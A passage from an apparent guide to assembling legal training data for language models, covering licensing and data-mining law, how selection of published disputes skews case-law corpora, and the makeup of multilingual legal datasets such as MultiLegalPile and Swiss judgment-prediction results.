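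That defence might have answered part of the copyright claim, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2004 that a publisher can own copyright in its headnotes and edited compilations, but not in the judges' reasons. The defence would not have answered the claim under the terms of use, a contract claim that does not depend on who owns the text. The parties have since settled on confidential terms, so no court has decided either point.

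A paid licence can still lead to a dispute if its terms are unclear. In 2021 Alexi, a Toronto company that makes AI tools for lawyers, licensed a database of American law from Fastcase. Fastcase later sued, alleging that Alexi had used the data to build a rival product. According to BetaKit's *Alexi escalates legal fight with Clio by filing antitrust claim*, Fastcase's parent company maintains that the licence rules out commercial or competitive use, while Alexi says its use was permitted and has countersued. Neither side had proved its allegations at the time of that report. A licence for training data should specify whether the buyer may train a model, sell it, and keep using it after the licence ends.

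In the United Kingdom, the National Archives publishes judgments on Find Case Law. The standard licence lets people copy and republish them, but doesn't cover computational analysis, which includes searching the judgments in bulk by program to extract information. For that, people must apply for a separate free licence and explain their project and how they will deal with risks to the people named. BAILII, an older charity-run site with a longer back catalogue, does not allow bulk downloading.

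France publishes judgments for reuse, but since 2019 it has been a crime to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban also covers reuse that has this effect unintentionally. It does not prevent anyone from training a model on French court decisions. A developer interested in norms has little use for the judges' names and can delete them before training.

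Courts also take documents down. In 2019, Canada's Supreme Court began posting scans of its older decisions, including about 6,000 from before 1970, most of them in only one language. A campaign group sued unsuccessfully to get them in both English and French, which would have cost up to $68.9 million. During the case, the Supreme Court removed all its pre-1970 decisions and sent readers to other databases, according to Mondaq's *"Non": Federal Court Refuses A $68.9 Million Translation Bill*. China's courts have withdrawn judgments on a far larger scale. A dataset that consists only of links can therefore shrink without its owner noticing.

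### Exceptions for text and data mining

Outside the United States, the copyright status of legal text varies, because the main international copyright treaty lets each country decide whether to protect official documents. German law excludes statutes, judgments and court-written headnotes from copyright, but not headnotes written by a private publisher. European Union law also gives the maker of a database a separate right if it invested substantially in collecting the contents, so the maker may have a claim over a large collection of judgments even where each judgment is free of copyright.

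The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns and other information. Both apply to databases as well as copyright works and require lawful access.

| Rule | Who can use it | For what purpose | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Scientific research | No, and a contract cannot override it |
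| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Any, including commercial | Yes, by an express reservation, which online should be machine-readable |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research | No, and a contract cannot override it |
| US, fair use | Anyone | No fixed list; courts weigh the four factors | Not under copyright law, but site terms may bind as a contract |

The same project can therefore be lawful at a university and unlawful at a company. If a German publisher has reserved its rights in a collection of annotated judgments, a university with a subscription may still mine it for research under Article 3. A company with the same subscription cannot rely on Article 4 and would need a licence. A university that plans to give its dataset to a company should first establish whether the company may use it, because permission to mine for research does not automatically cover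 the company's use.

### Open collections and their gaps

For American case law, a developer can avoid most of these problems by starting from collections that others have already cleared. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40,000 printed volumes for its Caselaw Access Project, which covers some 6.7 million decisions. A company paid for the scanning in return for limits on bulk use, which ended in 2024. Harvard removed the headnotes from volumes that might still be in copyright. The collection stops in 2020 and contains only decisions from official printed reports. Some of the text has errors because software transcribed the scans.

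CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, is more current. It collects new opinions from courts' websites and offers them in bulk. It also holds filings from PACER, which it gets largely through a browser extension called RECAP. When someone with the extension buys a document, a copy goes to the archive. Coverage of filings therefore depends on what people chose to buy, so the archive may have every filing in a famous lawsuit but only the docket entries for a routine disability benefits claim. Much of the work of state trial courts is in neither collection.

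In *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz describe a corpus of more than 132 million documents from 16 sources, including court records, statutes, regulations and patents. They screened the sources for contract terms as well as copyright, which matters after cases such as CanLII's. Most of the text is American, with some from the United Kingdom and the EU, and much of it is company filings and other government paperwork rather than norms.

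*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) is an eight-terabyte general corpus that includes American case law. The team accepted only public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. These performed about as well as early Llama models from Meta that were trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. This is good evidence that a small model does not need unlicensed text, though today's leading systems are far larger. The team also warned of "licence laundering", in which someone uploads another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so.

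A collection can also have stricter licence terms than the documents in it. Henderson and colleagues released *Pile of Law* under a licence that bars commercial use, although many of the documents are free for anyone to use. A company that wanted the federal opinions could get them from the courts or from CourtListener instead.

### What to record for each document

A developer needs a record for each document, because a single label for a whole corpus hides these differences. Creating the record when the document arrives is much easier than reconstructing it after a complaint. The example below uses the appeal court's opinion in the Ross case, with an invented download date.

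| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity: court or legislature, number and date | US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, No. 25-2153, 29 September 2026 |
| Type and author, separately for each layer kept | Opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves; no publisher's additions |
| Source: the exact address or bulk file, and the date of download | The court's own website, 5 December 2026 |
| Legal basis for copying | Work of a federal judge, so no US copyright |
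| Licence and site terms, with a saved copy of each | No licence needed; copy of the website's terms on file |
| Permitted uses: training, commercial use, passing the text on | All three |
| Version | Opinion as filed; rehearing refused on 2 December 2026 |
| Changes made | Page headers removed, footnotes kept |
| Checksum, a short code computed from the file that reveals any later alteration | Computed on download |
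| Date of the next check for corrections, withdrawal or new redactions | 5 June 2027 |

The record for a statute should include the dates when that version was in force, and the record for a technical standard should name the edition the law adopted. Where the legal basis is an exception, the record should also name the country and the organisation relying on it, since a later owner of the dataset may not qualify for it.

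## How disputes become published decisions and what that does to the data

A developer who could lawfully copy every published judgment would still see only a small and unusual fraction of people's disputes. Before a decision can enter a corpus, somebody has to notice a wrong, complain, sue and refuse to settle. A judge then has to write reasons, and a court or publisher has to release them. Some kinds of dispute drop out more often than others. This produces a selection effect, meaning that the cases a researcher can observe differ systematically from the rest.

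### From grievance to published decision

A patient whose clinic confirmed to her employer that she had an appointment may never learn about the call. If she does, she may let it pass, or complain to the clinic and accept an apology. The ranchers of Shasta County resolved nearly all their disputes over stray cattle without going to court, so those disputes produced no judgments.

If the patient sues in the United States, she will probably settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), a review of four decades of research, puts the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. Elsewhere it is often 20 per cent or lower. American judges also resolve many cases on motions, which are requests for a ruling without a full trial, and some of those rulings concern only a missed deadline.

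In American criminal courts, most defendants plead guilty, often after bargaining with the prosecutor. The judge then does not need to explain why the conduct broke the law. A plea can also mislabel the conduct in the training data, because a defendant may admit to a lesser offence than the one he committed.

According to *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a statistical study, federal trial judges decide most cases without a written opinion, often on procedural grounds and rarely after a trial. The Federal Supplement, a printed series of those courts' decisions, includes only 2,816 from 2016, according to Martin's work on unpublished opinions.

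The losing side then chooses whether to pay for an appeal. Appeal judges usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and concentrate on disputed points of law. Their opinions are therefore a good source of reasoning about unsettled rules, but they contain fewer ordinary applications of settled ones.

Legal rules unrelated to data also affect which disputes researchers can study. *Law as a Lamppost* (Freilich, 2025) gives the example of the rules that decide whether an American case belongs in federal or state court. These rules are meant to protect out-of-state litigants and manage caseloads, but they also determine which cases are available for research, because federal records are easier to obtain. Property sales are public records in the United States and leases usually are not, which is why there is good data on foreclosures and poor data on evictions. That gap would affect a developer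 who wanted to teach a model how landlords should treat tenants.

### Why close cases go to trial

The standard account of which disputes reach trial is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). It represents each dispute as a point on a line, placed according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further right the point lies. The legal standard is a fixed point on the same line, and the plaintiff wins if the dispute lies at or to the right of it and otherwise loses.

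Both sides know where the standard lies, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. From that estimate, each works out the chance that the plaintiff would win. The plaintiff will accept any settlement that leaves her at least as well off as a trial would, and the defendant will pay any sum that costs him no more than a trial. They go to trial when no sum satisfies both, which happens when

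p − d > (C − S) / J

where p is the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, d is the defendant's estimate of that same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling and J is the amount at stake.

Suppose the patient claims $100,000, a trial would cost each side $20,000 and a settlement would cost each side $5,000. The right-hand side is ($40,000 − $10,000) / $100,000, or 0.3. If she puts her chance of winning at 70 per cent and the clinic puts it at 60, the gap is only 10 percentage points. She would accept anything above $55,000 and the clinic would pay up to $75,000, so they settle. If the clinic instead puts her chance at 30 per cent, it will pay no more than $45,000, and the case goes to trial.

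Large gaps of this kind are more likely when a case lies near the legal standard. Klerman and Lee show why with two examples. In both, the parties' errors follow a bell curve, and their estimates of the case differ by one standard deviation, the usual measure of the curve's spread. In the first, the plaintiff believes that her case lies exactly on the standard, so she puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent. The defendant places the case one standard deviation further in the defendant's favour and puts her chance at 16 per cent. The gap is 34 points, which is enough for a trial in the clinic example. In the second, both estimates lie two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour. The plaintiff puts her chance at about 2 per cent and the defendant puts it at 0.1 per cent. They disagree just as much about the facts, but their predictions differ by only about two points, so they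 settle.

In the model, people settle whenever there is a sum both sides would accept. Real negotiators sometimes miss such a sum, for example because one side's final offer is too low, so some clear cases can also go to trial.

### The 50 per cent prediction

If only cases very near the standard went to trial, about half would fall on each side of it. Priest and Klein therefore predicted that the share of trials plaintiffs win would tend towards 50 per cent, whatever the law required and however most defendants behaved. They made an exception for cases where one side has more at stake than the other. A doctor who could lose his reputation as well as his money will pay more to settle a case he might lose, so plaintiffs should win fewer than half of the malpractice cases that reach trial.

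The prediction becomes exact only as the two sides' errors shrink towards zero, and at that limit there would be no trials to observe. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to the limit because only about 1 per cent of cases went to trial, and they inferred that the rest settled. They overlooked cases that judges decide on motions. About two-thirds of American cases settle, so American litigation is some way from the limit, and litigation in most other countries is further away.

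Later economists also modeled disputes in which one side knows more than the other. Suppose a doctor knows whether he made a mistake and the patient does not. Doctors who made one are more likely to accept the patient's settlement offer, so those who go to trial disproportionately did nothing wrong. In such a model, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial can be anything, depending on the mix of defendants. But trials are still an unrepresentative sample of disputes, which was the 1984 article's more basic claim.

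Researchers who compare plaintiffs' win rate at trial with 50 per cent usually find that it differs. This is weak evidence against the model, because the two sides often have unequal stakes and too many cases go to trial for the 50 per cent prediction to apply. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, ran a better test by comparing types of case and judges with different trial rates. Plaintiffs won close to half the time where around 10 per cent of cases went to trial, but their win rate varied widely where trials were common. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, found that the model fitted four of the six types of case they examined.

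Studies with data on settled cases are rarer and more useful to someone building a corpus. Studdert and Mello asked experts to review the files of American malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the claims that did not. A corpus of malpractice trials would therefore over-represent doctors who had made no error. Klerman found the opposite pattern in private prosecutions from thirteenth-century England, during a period when judges began taking jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82 per cent of the cases that had not settled and 37 per cent of those that had.

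There is also some evidence that selection can be slight. Helland, Klerman and Lee (*Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, 2018) compared settlements and court awards in New York, using confidential statements filed by lawyers. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment once they allowed for the cases plaintiffs lost. They noted that models with selection could also produce this result. So a developer has good reason to expect a distortion but cannot assume its direction or size without checking the relevant area of law.

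Researchers also disagree about whether success rates can be used to infer anything about the law. If tenants won 40 per cent of trials before a reform and 55 per cent afterwards, the law may have become more generous to them, or landlords may have started settling different cases. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) argued that such changes can be informative because selection is only partial. Gelbach (2016) replied that this was "unduly optimistic". For teaching norms, it is safer to use what the courts held about the reform than how often each side won.

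### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the distortion can become. Suppose that 1,000 disputes arise about the disclosure of medical records. The disclosure was clearly lawful in 700 of them, clearly unlawful in 200 and doubtful in the other 100. A court that heard all the doubtful cases would find the disclosure unlawful in half of them. Clear cases rarely produce a published decision, but 30 per cent of the doubtful ones do.

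| Type of dispute | Disputes | Violations | Publication rate | Published cases | Published violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 700 | 0 | 1% | 7 | 0 |
| Clearly unlawful | 200 | 200 | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 50 | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | | 39 | 17 |

Violations make up 25 per cent of the disputes but 44 per cent of the published cases, and doubtful cases rise from 10 per cent to 77 per cent. A model trained on the 39 decisions could easily learn that disclosing a record is unlawful almost half the time and that the answer is usually debatable.

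A statistician can correct the first figure by weighting each case by the inverse of its publication rate. Each clear case then counts as 100 disputes and each doubtful case as 3⅓. The weighted total is 700 + 200 + 100 = 1,000 disputes. Of these, 200 + 50 = 250 are violations, which is the true rate of 25 per cent.

After the correction, the estimate depends mostly on nine documents. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 1,000,000 / 90,333, or about 11. The 39 weighted cases therefore provide about as much information on the overall share of violations as 11 cases drawn at random. If, by chance, one clearly unlawful case had been published instead of two, the estimate would have been 17 per cent. With three, it would have been 32 per cent.

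The example is also easier than the real task because it supplies the publication rates. In practice, someone has to estimate those rates, and if no clear cases are published, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

### Unpublished and missing opinions in the United States

An American appeal court can designate a decision as "unpublished", which means it does not set a precedent. McAlister, in *Downright Indifference*, reports that such decisions now account for nearly 90 per cent of the work of the federal appeal courts. Many are available online despite the name. They are often short and perfunctory, and one federal judge called them "not safe for human consumption". McAlister argues that the courts routinely give poor people's appeals this second-class treatment.

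Judges tend to leave decisions unpublished when they think the answer is plain. Unpublished decisions are therefore useful for teaching a model norms, because they contain many of the clear cases that are scarce among precedents. But a decision that settles an appeal in two paragraphs may not describe the facts well enough for a model to connect them with the result.

Other decisions are missing from the usual databases. McAlister (2021), in *Missing Decisions*, compared the totals that federal appeal courts reported with what Westlaw and Lexis contained. For most of these courts, at least 25 per cent of the decisions on the merits were missing. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a response to her article, calls it an important contribution but notes that it relied on summary tables and left out the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. Researchers can use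 summary tables to measure the size of a gap, but can learn little from them about the individual cases in it.

McAlister (2023) found that thousands of decisions a year in appeals by people without lawyers do not appear on the courts' free websites, and so never reach usable commercial databases. A corpus built from those databases will have too few such cases. A collection limited to officially printed reports, such as Harvard's, probably omits even more of them.

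Legal researchers have known about the problem for decades. In 1990, Siegelman and Donohue compared employment discrimination cases with and without published opinions in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, and urged more caution in using opinions as data if the two groups differed. Researchers have continued to rely on published opinions, partly because unpublished decisions are harder to collect. *The Problem of Data Bias* cites a re-examination of 14 studies of appeal judges, nine of which had excluded unpublished decisions.

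The choice of data source can change a study's results. Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, compared several sources of federal trial court data and found vast differences in which cases and motions each one showed. These differences could affect litigants' measured success rates, and even whether judges appointed by presidents of different parties appeared to behave differently.

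### Missing and withdrawn judgments in China

China has one of the largest public collections of judgments in the world. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court told courts to put most of their decisions on a website, China Judgments Online. By July 2026 it held more than 166 million, according to Wu and Yang in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*. But annual uploads fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023, according to the court's own figures, reported in South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop*. Uploads then partly recovered, to more than 8.1 million in the first eleven months of 2024, by the court's count in Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024). For comparison, Chinese courts dealt with more than 37 million cases in 2025, according to CGTN's *China's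 top court report* (2026).

Chinese courts do not systematically publish totals for each court, so Wu and Yang and their colleagues estimated them from case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order every year, which leaves visible gaps when some judgments are missing. Allied statisticians used a similar method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If k cases are visible and the highest number among them is m, the estimated total is

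m + m/k − 1

Suppose a division has published cases 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. Then m is 11 and k is 7, and the estimate is 11 + 1.57 − 1, or about 12 cases. The formula assumes that the published case numbers are a random sample, so it would underestimate the total if a court stopped uploading in October.

The team checked its estimates against 110 totals from courts' work reports and internal statistics. The median error was 4.1 per cent for criminal cases and 9.5 per cent for civil and administrative cases. It estimated that courts published about 68 per cent of criminal cases, 57 per cent of administrative cases and 40 per cent of civil cases from 2013 to 2018. Courts in western regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang published less than many on the coast. Some of the gap in civil cases reflects privacy in family disputes and mediation, so a model's training data would include relatively little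 about how courts handle divorce.

The method depends on courts leaving case numbers in the decisions they publish. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that many courts had been removing these numbers, along with judges' names, until the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop in January 2026.

Courts have also withdrawn judgments after publishing them. For *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023), Liebman, Stern and colleagues searched the site in August 2020 and again in July 2021 for decisions made between 2013 and 2018. The number of criminal decisions had dropped by 633,153, or 9 per cent. The researchers had their own copy of the site up to September 2018, so they could see which offences the missing cases involved.

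| Offence | Decisions from 2015 in the researchers' copy | Decisions from 2015 online in July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and causing trouble | 23,044 | 0 |
| Illegal business activities | 4,603 | 1 |
| Extortion | 4,152 | 0 |
| Counterfeiting registered trademarks | 1,063 | 598 |
| Slander | 12 | 0 |

Most of the removed cases were routine. Liebman and colleagues think a few awkward cases led officials to withdraw every case involving the same crime, which they call "sensitivity contagion". The likely motives included protecting the image of the courts and other state bodies, hiding social problems and discouraging copycat crimes. Some of the removals appear to have been decided locally. Guangdong province removed all 84 of its trial decisions on trafficking women or children, while many other provinces removed only a few.

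These deletions matter for a model learning norms because "picking quarrels and causing trouble" is a vague offence, and the decisions show what conduct courts have treated as covered by it. A copy of the site made in 2018 would include tens of thousands of examples, but one made in 2021 would include almost none, leaving the model with little more than the wording of the offence in the criminal code.

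The Supreme People's Court runs a separate public archive of selected cases, which held 5,040 cases in July 2025, according to China Daily's *Online archive enhances public's legal awareness* (2025). The court reviews each case for its reference value before adding it. This makes the archive easier to train on than millions of uneven judgments, but the archive shows how the Supreme People's Court wants the law applied, which may differ from how ordinary courts apply it.

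### What close cases teach and what they leave out

The over-representation of close cases also has advantages. Suppose landlords must restore broken heating within a reasonable time, and courts have ruled that five and seven days were acceptable in winter but nine and eleven were too long. Those four decisions place the line between seven and nine days. A thousand more decisions about landlords who sent a plumber the same afternoon would not narrow that range. Judges also tend to explain their reasoning more fully when a case is doubtful, so a model can learn which facts made the difference.

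But a model trained only on those four decisions would have no example of a landlord who left tenants without heating all winter, because his lawyer would have told him to settle. A person would see at once that three months is worse than eleven days, but a language model might not extend the pattern in the same way, especially for norms that don't reduce to a number of days. It may present settled duties as open questions and give a landlord arguments for not fixing the boiler when it should tell him to fix it.

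In close cases, the winner may depend on the judge, the witnesses or the quality of the lawyers, so two decisions on similar facts can go opposite ways. If a developer reduces each decision to "lawful" or "unlawful", the model receives contradictory labels without the reasons that might reconcile them.

Settled norms still appear indirectly in hard cases. A judge deciding whether eleven days was too long to repair the heating will usually begin by stating that a landlord must repair it, which neither side disputes. Statutes also contain many such rules. The imbalance is therefore probably less harmful in continued pretraining, where the model reads whole judgments, than in fine-tuning on facts and outcomes alone.

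### Correcting the imbalance

Developers can use dockets, the courts' running lists of what happened in each case, to estimate how many disputes there are for each published decision, because dockets include cases that settled or ended without an opinion. Gelbach (2024) used docket data on more than 500,000 federal cases, each of which he could follow for at least seven years. But a docket entry that records a settlement does not show whether the defendant had broken the law, and disputes that never reached a court have no docket.

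Agency decisions can fill some of the gap with actual rulings. Officials decide large numbers of routine matters, such as benefit claims and licence applications, often without lawyers on either side, and many of these have an obvious answer. But agency data is also incomplete. Freilich points out that American workers' compensation data covers injuries to employees but not to independent contractors, which nobody records systematically. An agency that chooses which complaints to investigate adds a further selection effect.

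Weighting works better for estimating how common violations are than for training. In the example of the 39 decisions, the nine clear cases receive 90 per cent of the total weight. Training a model with these weights would in effect repeat the same nine documents many times, and the model might memorise their details instead of learning the norm.

Adding clear cases avoids that repetition. To match the true proportions while keeping all 30 doubtful decisions, the developer would need 203 more clearly lawful cases, for a total of 210, and 58 more clearly unlawful ones, for a total of 60. Unpublished opinions and agency rulings are the obvious sources, and lawyers can also invent cases from the rule. Exact proportions matter less than having enough clear cases on both sides. A developer who mainly wants the model to learn where the line between lawful and unlawful falls might reasonably keep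 a larger share of doubtful cases than occurs in real life.

Whatever the mix, each case should be labeled with its outcome and with how doubtful that outcome was. The model can then learn to answer firmly when a landlord ignored a broken boiler all winter and cautiously when a landlord took eight days to fix it. The developer should also set aside some clear cases for testing, since a test made up only of published decisions would have the same imbalance.

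## Choosing legal systems and languages

A developer who chooses which countries' legal documents to train on is also choosing norms, because the same facts can fall under different rules. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid membership on a website and then regrets it. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the parents' consent, given before or after the purchase. A model trained only on Californian cases would learn that the decision belongs to the teenager, while one trained only on German cases would learn that it belongs to the parents.

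### Judgments from four countries

Legal systems differ in their documents as well as their rules. The table compares typical judgments, but these judgments come from courts at different levels, and individual judges vary.

| Judgment | Facts | Reasons | Dissents | Cited rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US appeal court | Often told at length | Long, with comparisons to earlier cases | Published and signed | Precedents and statutes |
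| French Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases | Brief, since the court normally accepts the lower court's findings | Traditionally very short | Not published | An article of a code or statute |
| German Federal Court of Justice | Summarised in their own section | Detailed, in a separate section | Not published | Code sections, earlier decisions and scholarly commentaries |
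| Chinese trial court | Each side's claims, then the court's findings | Often short | Rarely published | Articles of statutes, listed before the order |

American court opinions usually give an AI system the most help in connecting facts with a result. A dissent adds a second judge's view of the same facts and shows that the question was close. But if developers don't separate the dissent from the majority opinion, the system will learn the losing view as if it were law.

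Until 2019, a Cour de cassation judgment was usually a single long sentence, broken into clauses beginning "whereas". The court now uses ordinary sentences and numbered paragraphs, and it explains important decisions more fully. An older judgment gives a model the rule and the outcome but few of the steps between them. If the developer can get the lower court's judgment, it would supply more of the facts.

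German judges often work through the conditions of a statutory rule one by one, which makes their judgments good material for learning how to apply a code. Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, so a program can take the court's findings as the input and its ruling as the desired answer. However, *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that about 10 per cent of the case documents it analysed had errors in the standard phrases that mark each section. A program relying on those phrases could mistake one side's allegation for a finding.

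### Codes, cases and unwritten law

A corpus weighted towards court opinions suits common-law systems better than civil-law ones, because common-law opinions state much of the law. A civil-law judgment often assumes that the reader can consult the code. For example, the Cour de cassation may cite article 1240 of the French Civil Code, which requires a person whose fault harms someone else to compensate for the damage, and go straight to whether the lower court applied it correctly. The article is one sentence long, but French courts have applied it in thousands of decisions, so a text's word count in a corpus is a poor guide to its importance. A developer can correct for this by attaching the cited article to each judgment.

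Tests can also be biased toward case law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, points out that tests from common-law countries focus more on comparing cases and precedents than on interpreting statutes. A developer who used only those tests might wrongly conclude that adding legal codes to the corpus had little effect.

Some binding law has no official text. South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is applicable, and much of that law consists of what communities actually do. Colonial officials and judges sometimes distorted customs when they wrote them down, and communities kept changing their practices afterwards. In 2019, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that a customary marriage could be valid even though the bride's family had not formally handed her over. A model could learn from the decision that this step is not essential,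 but it would learn much less about the parts of the marriage that nobody disputed.

Religious law usually has plenty of text, but the state often doesn't publish it. Until a new civil code took effect in December 2023, Saudi judges decided contract disputes largely from the writings of Islamic jurists. A complete collection of Saudi statutes compiled in 2020 would have left out most of the country's contract law.

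### What MultiLegalPile contains

*MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) is a 689-gigabyte collection of legal text from 17 jurisdictions, in the 24 official languages of the European Union. Its largest part is the 292-gigabyte *Pile of Law*, which is 99 per cent American by the team's count. The rest consists of 179 gigabytes of EU documents, 106 of legal web pages, and 112 that the team collected from national sources. English accounts for more than half of the words, and case law for more than half of the text. Contracts make up less than 10 per cent because most are private.

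The national sources are unbalanced in a different way. Brazilian judgments account for 12.6 billion of their 24.2 billion words, more than ten times the total for French-language judgments from four countries. Because Brazil publishes so many of its decisions, judgments make up 69 per cent of the words in this part of the corpus, compared with 36 per cent if Brazil is excluded.

| Language | Judgments in the national sources (million words) | Legislation in the national sources (million words) |
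|---|---|---|
| French | Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Switzerland: 1,172 | Belgium, Switzerland: 600 |
| German | Germany, Switzerland: 1,786 | Germany, Switzerland: 513 |
| Italian | Switzerland: 407 | Switzerland: 543 |
| Portuguese | Brazil: 12,613 | None |
| Czech | Czechia: 571 | None |
| Dutch | None | Belgium: 551 |
| Polish | None | Poland: 299 |

The language labels in the table can be misleading. All the Italian text comes from Switzerland, and all the Portuguese text comes from Brazil. The text from France includes judgments but no legislation, so a model would read decisions citing the French codes but would see the codes themselves only where another document quoted them. The Polish material includes statutes but no judgments applying them.

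The files are sorted by type of text, language and jurisdiction, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MultiLegalPile*, so a developer can identify the country of origin for most documents. This is harder for the web pages, because the team found them by searching for citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8", which several countries use.

Niklaus and colleagues reduced the dominance of American text during training by sampling from smaller languages more often than their size would justify. In the usual version of this method, the share of training text drawn from a language is

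nᵢ^α / (n₁^α + n₂^α + …)

where nᵢ is the amount of text in that language and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a corpus is 90 per cent English and 10 per cent Italian, an α of 0.5 gives 75 per cent English and 25 per cent Italian. The cost is that the model sees the same Italian documents more often. The method also does nothing about where those documents come from, so in this corpus it would mostly add repetitions of Swiss law.

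The team also trained a separate model for each language. These models beat the general multilingual model they started from in 21 of the 24 languages. Averaged across languages, they scored 53.5 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights rare and common answer categories equally. The comparable model trained on all 24 languages together got the same score. This result has limited relevance to norms because the only tests available in all 24 languages involved labelling EU laws by topic and picking out names and other details.

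### Korean, Chinese, Indian, Arabic and African collections

*MultiLegalPile* leaves out most of the world's languages, and developers elsewhere have built their own collections. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) adapted an 11.5-billion-parameter Korean model to Korean law. They gave complete statutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it write questions and answers and quote the passage supporting each answer. A program then discarded every example whose supporting passage did not appear word for word in the statute. This catches invented quotations but does not check that the answer follows from the passage.

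The team compared three ways of using these examples. The model got 64 per cent of multiple-choice questions right with only the question as input and the answer as output. Requiring it to produce the supporting passage as well reduced this to 56 per cent. Supplying the passage with the question gave 65 per cent, and the team adopted this method.

LegalMidm scored 41.1 on ROUGE-L in the team's writing and question-answering tasks, against 30.6 for the best of four larger models. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order. When GPT-4o graded the same answers for quality, the scores were almost level, at 7.87 and 7.80. LegalMidm's advantage may therefore come mostly from sounding more like a Korean legal document. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of legal knowledge. LegalMidm got 65 per cent right and the next best model 45 per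 cent, though on only 100 questions.

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models for Chinese law. Their main training corpus has about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and they trained on legal and general text in a ratio of six to four. For the legal part, they kept only Chinese documents, including judgments, statutes, textbooks and commentaries. They considered the reasoning in real legal documents too implicit or fragmented, so they had another model write examples, based on scholarly sources, that spell out the steps. Such examples may be easier to learn from than a terse judgment, but a model reconstructed the steps, so they don't have a judge's authority.

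The LegalOne team also kept only legal documents from the past five years and prioritised provisions still in force. This is sensible because China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, and older judgments may apply repealed statutes. But Chinese courts sharply reduced their uploads of judgments after 2020, so the filter favours years in which a smaller share of decisions was published.

Indian collections are mostly in English, so they can easily be added to an American corpus and then confused with it. Hou and colleagues list two Indian datasets of case documents. Indian law combines British-derived common law with statutes, custom and religious law, and the rules on marriage and inheritance often depend on a person's religion. Labeling documents on those subjects only as "India" would not be enough.

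The survey's table of pretraining datasets lists none in Arabic and none devoted to an African country. Arabic text would add Islamic family law, but Arabic-speaking countries have different legal systems, just as English-speaking countries do. Egypt has had a civil code influenced by French law since the 1940s, long before Saudi Arabia enacted its own. African judgments would add disputes in which courts must decide what a custom is and whether it is compatible with a modern constitution. Free legal websites already publish many of these judgments.

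### Transfer between languages and countries

Switzerland is a good place to test whether a model can learn from another language, because its federal laws have authoritative versions in German, French and Italian. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) provides 85,000 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020. About 50,000 are in German, 31,000 in French and only 4,000 in Italian. The task is to predict from the facts of a case whether the court approved the request, at least in part, or dismissed it.

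The court dismissed about 80 per cent of the requests, so a program that always predicted dismissal would be right that often, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44. The same three researchers then trained XLM-R, a general multilingual model, on different combinations of cases (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022, *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*). They also added about 30,000 cases from India's Supreme Court, machine-translated into the three Swiss languages.

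| Training cases | German | French | Italian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases in the tested language only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 |
| Swiss cases in the other two languages only | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 61.7 |
| Swiss cases in all three languages | 68.9 | 71.1 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| The same, plus machine translations of each Swiss case | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| The same, plus translated Indian cases | 70.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
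| Translated Indian cases only | 50.4 | 47.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 |

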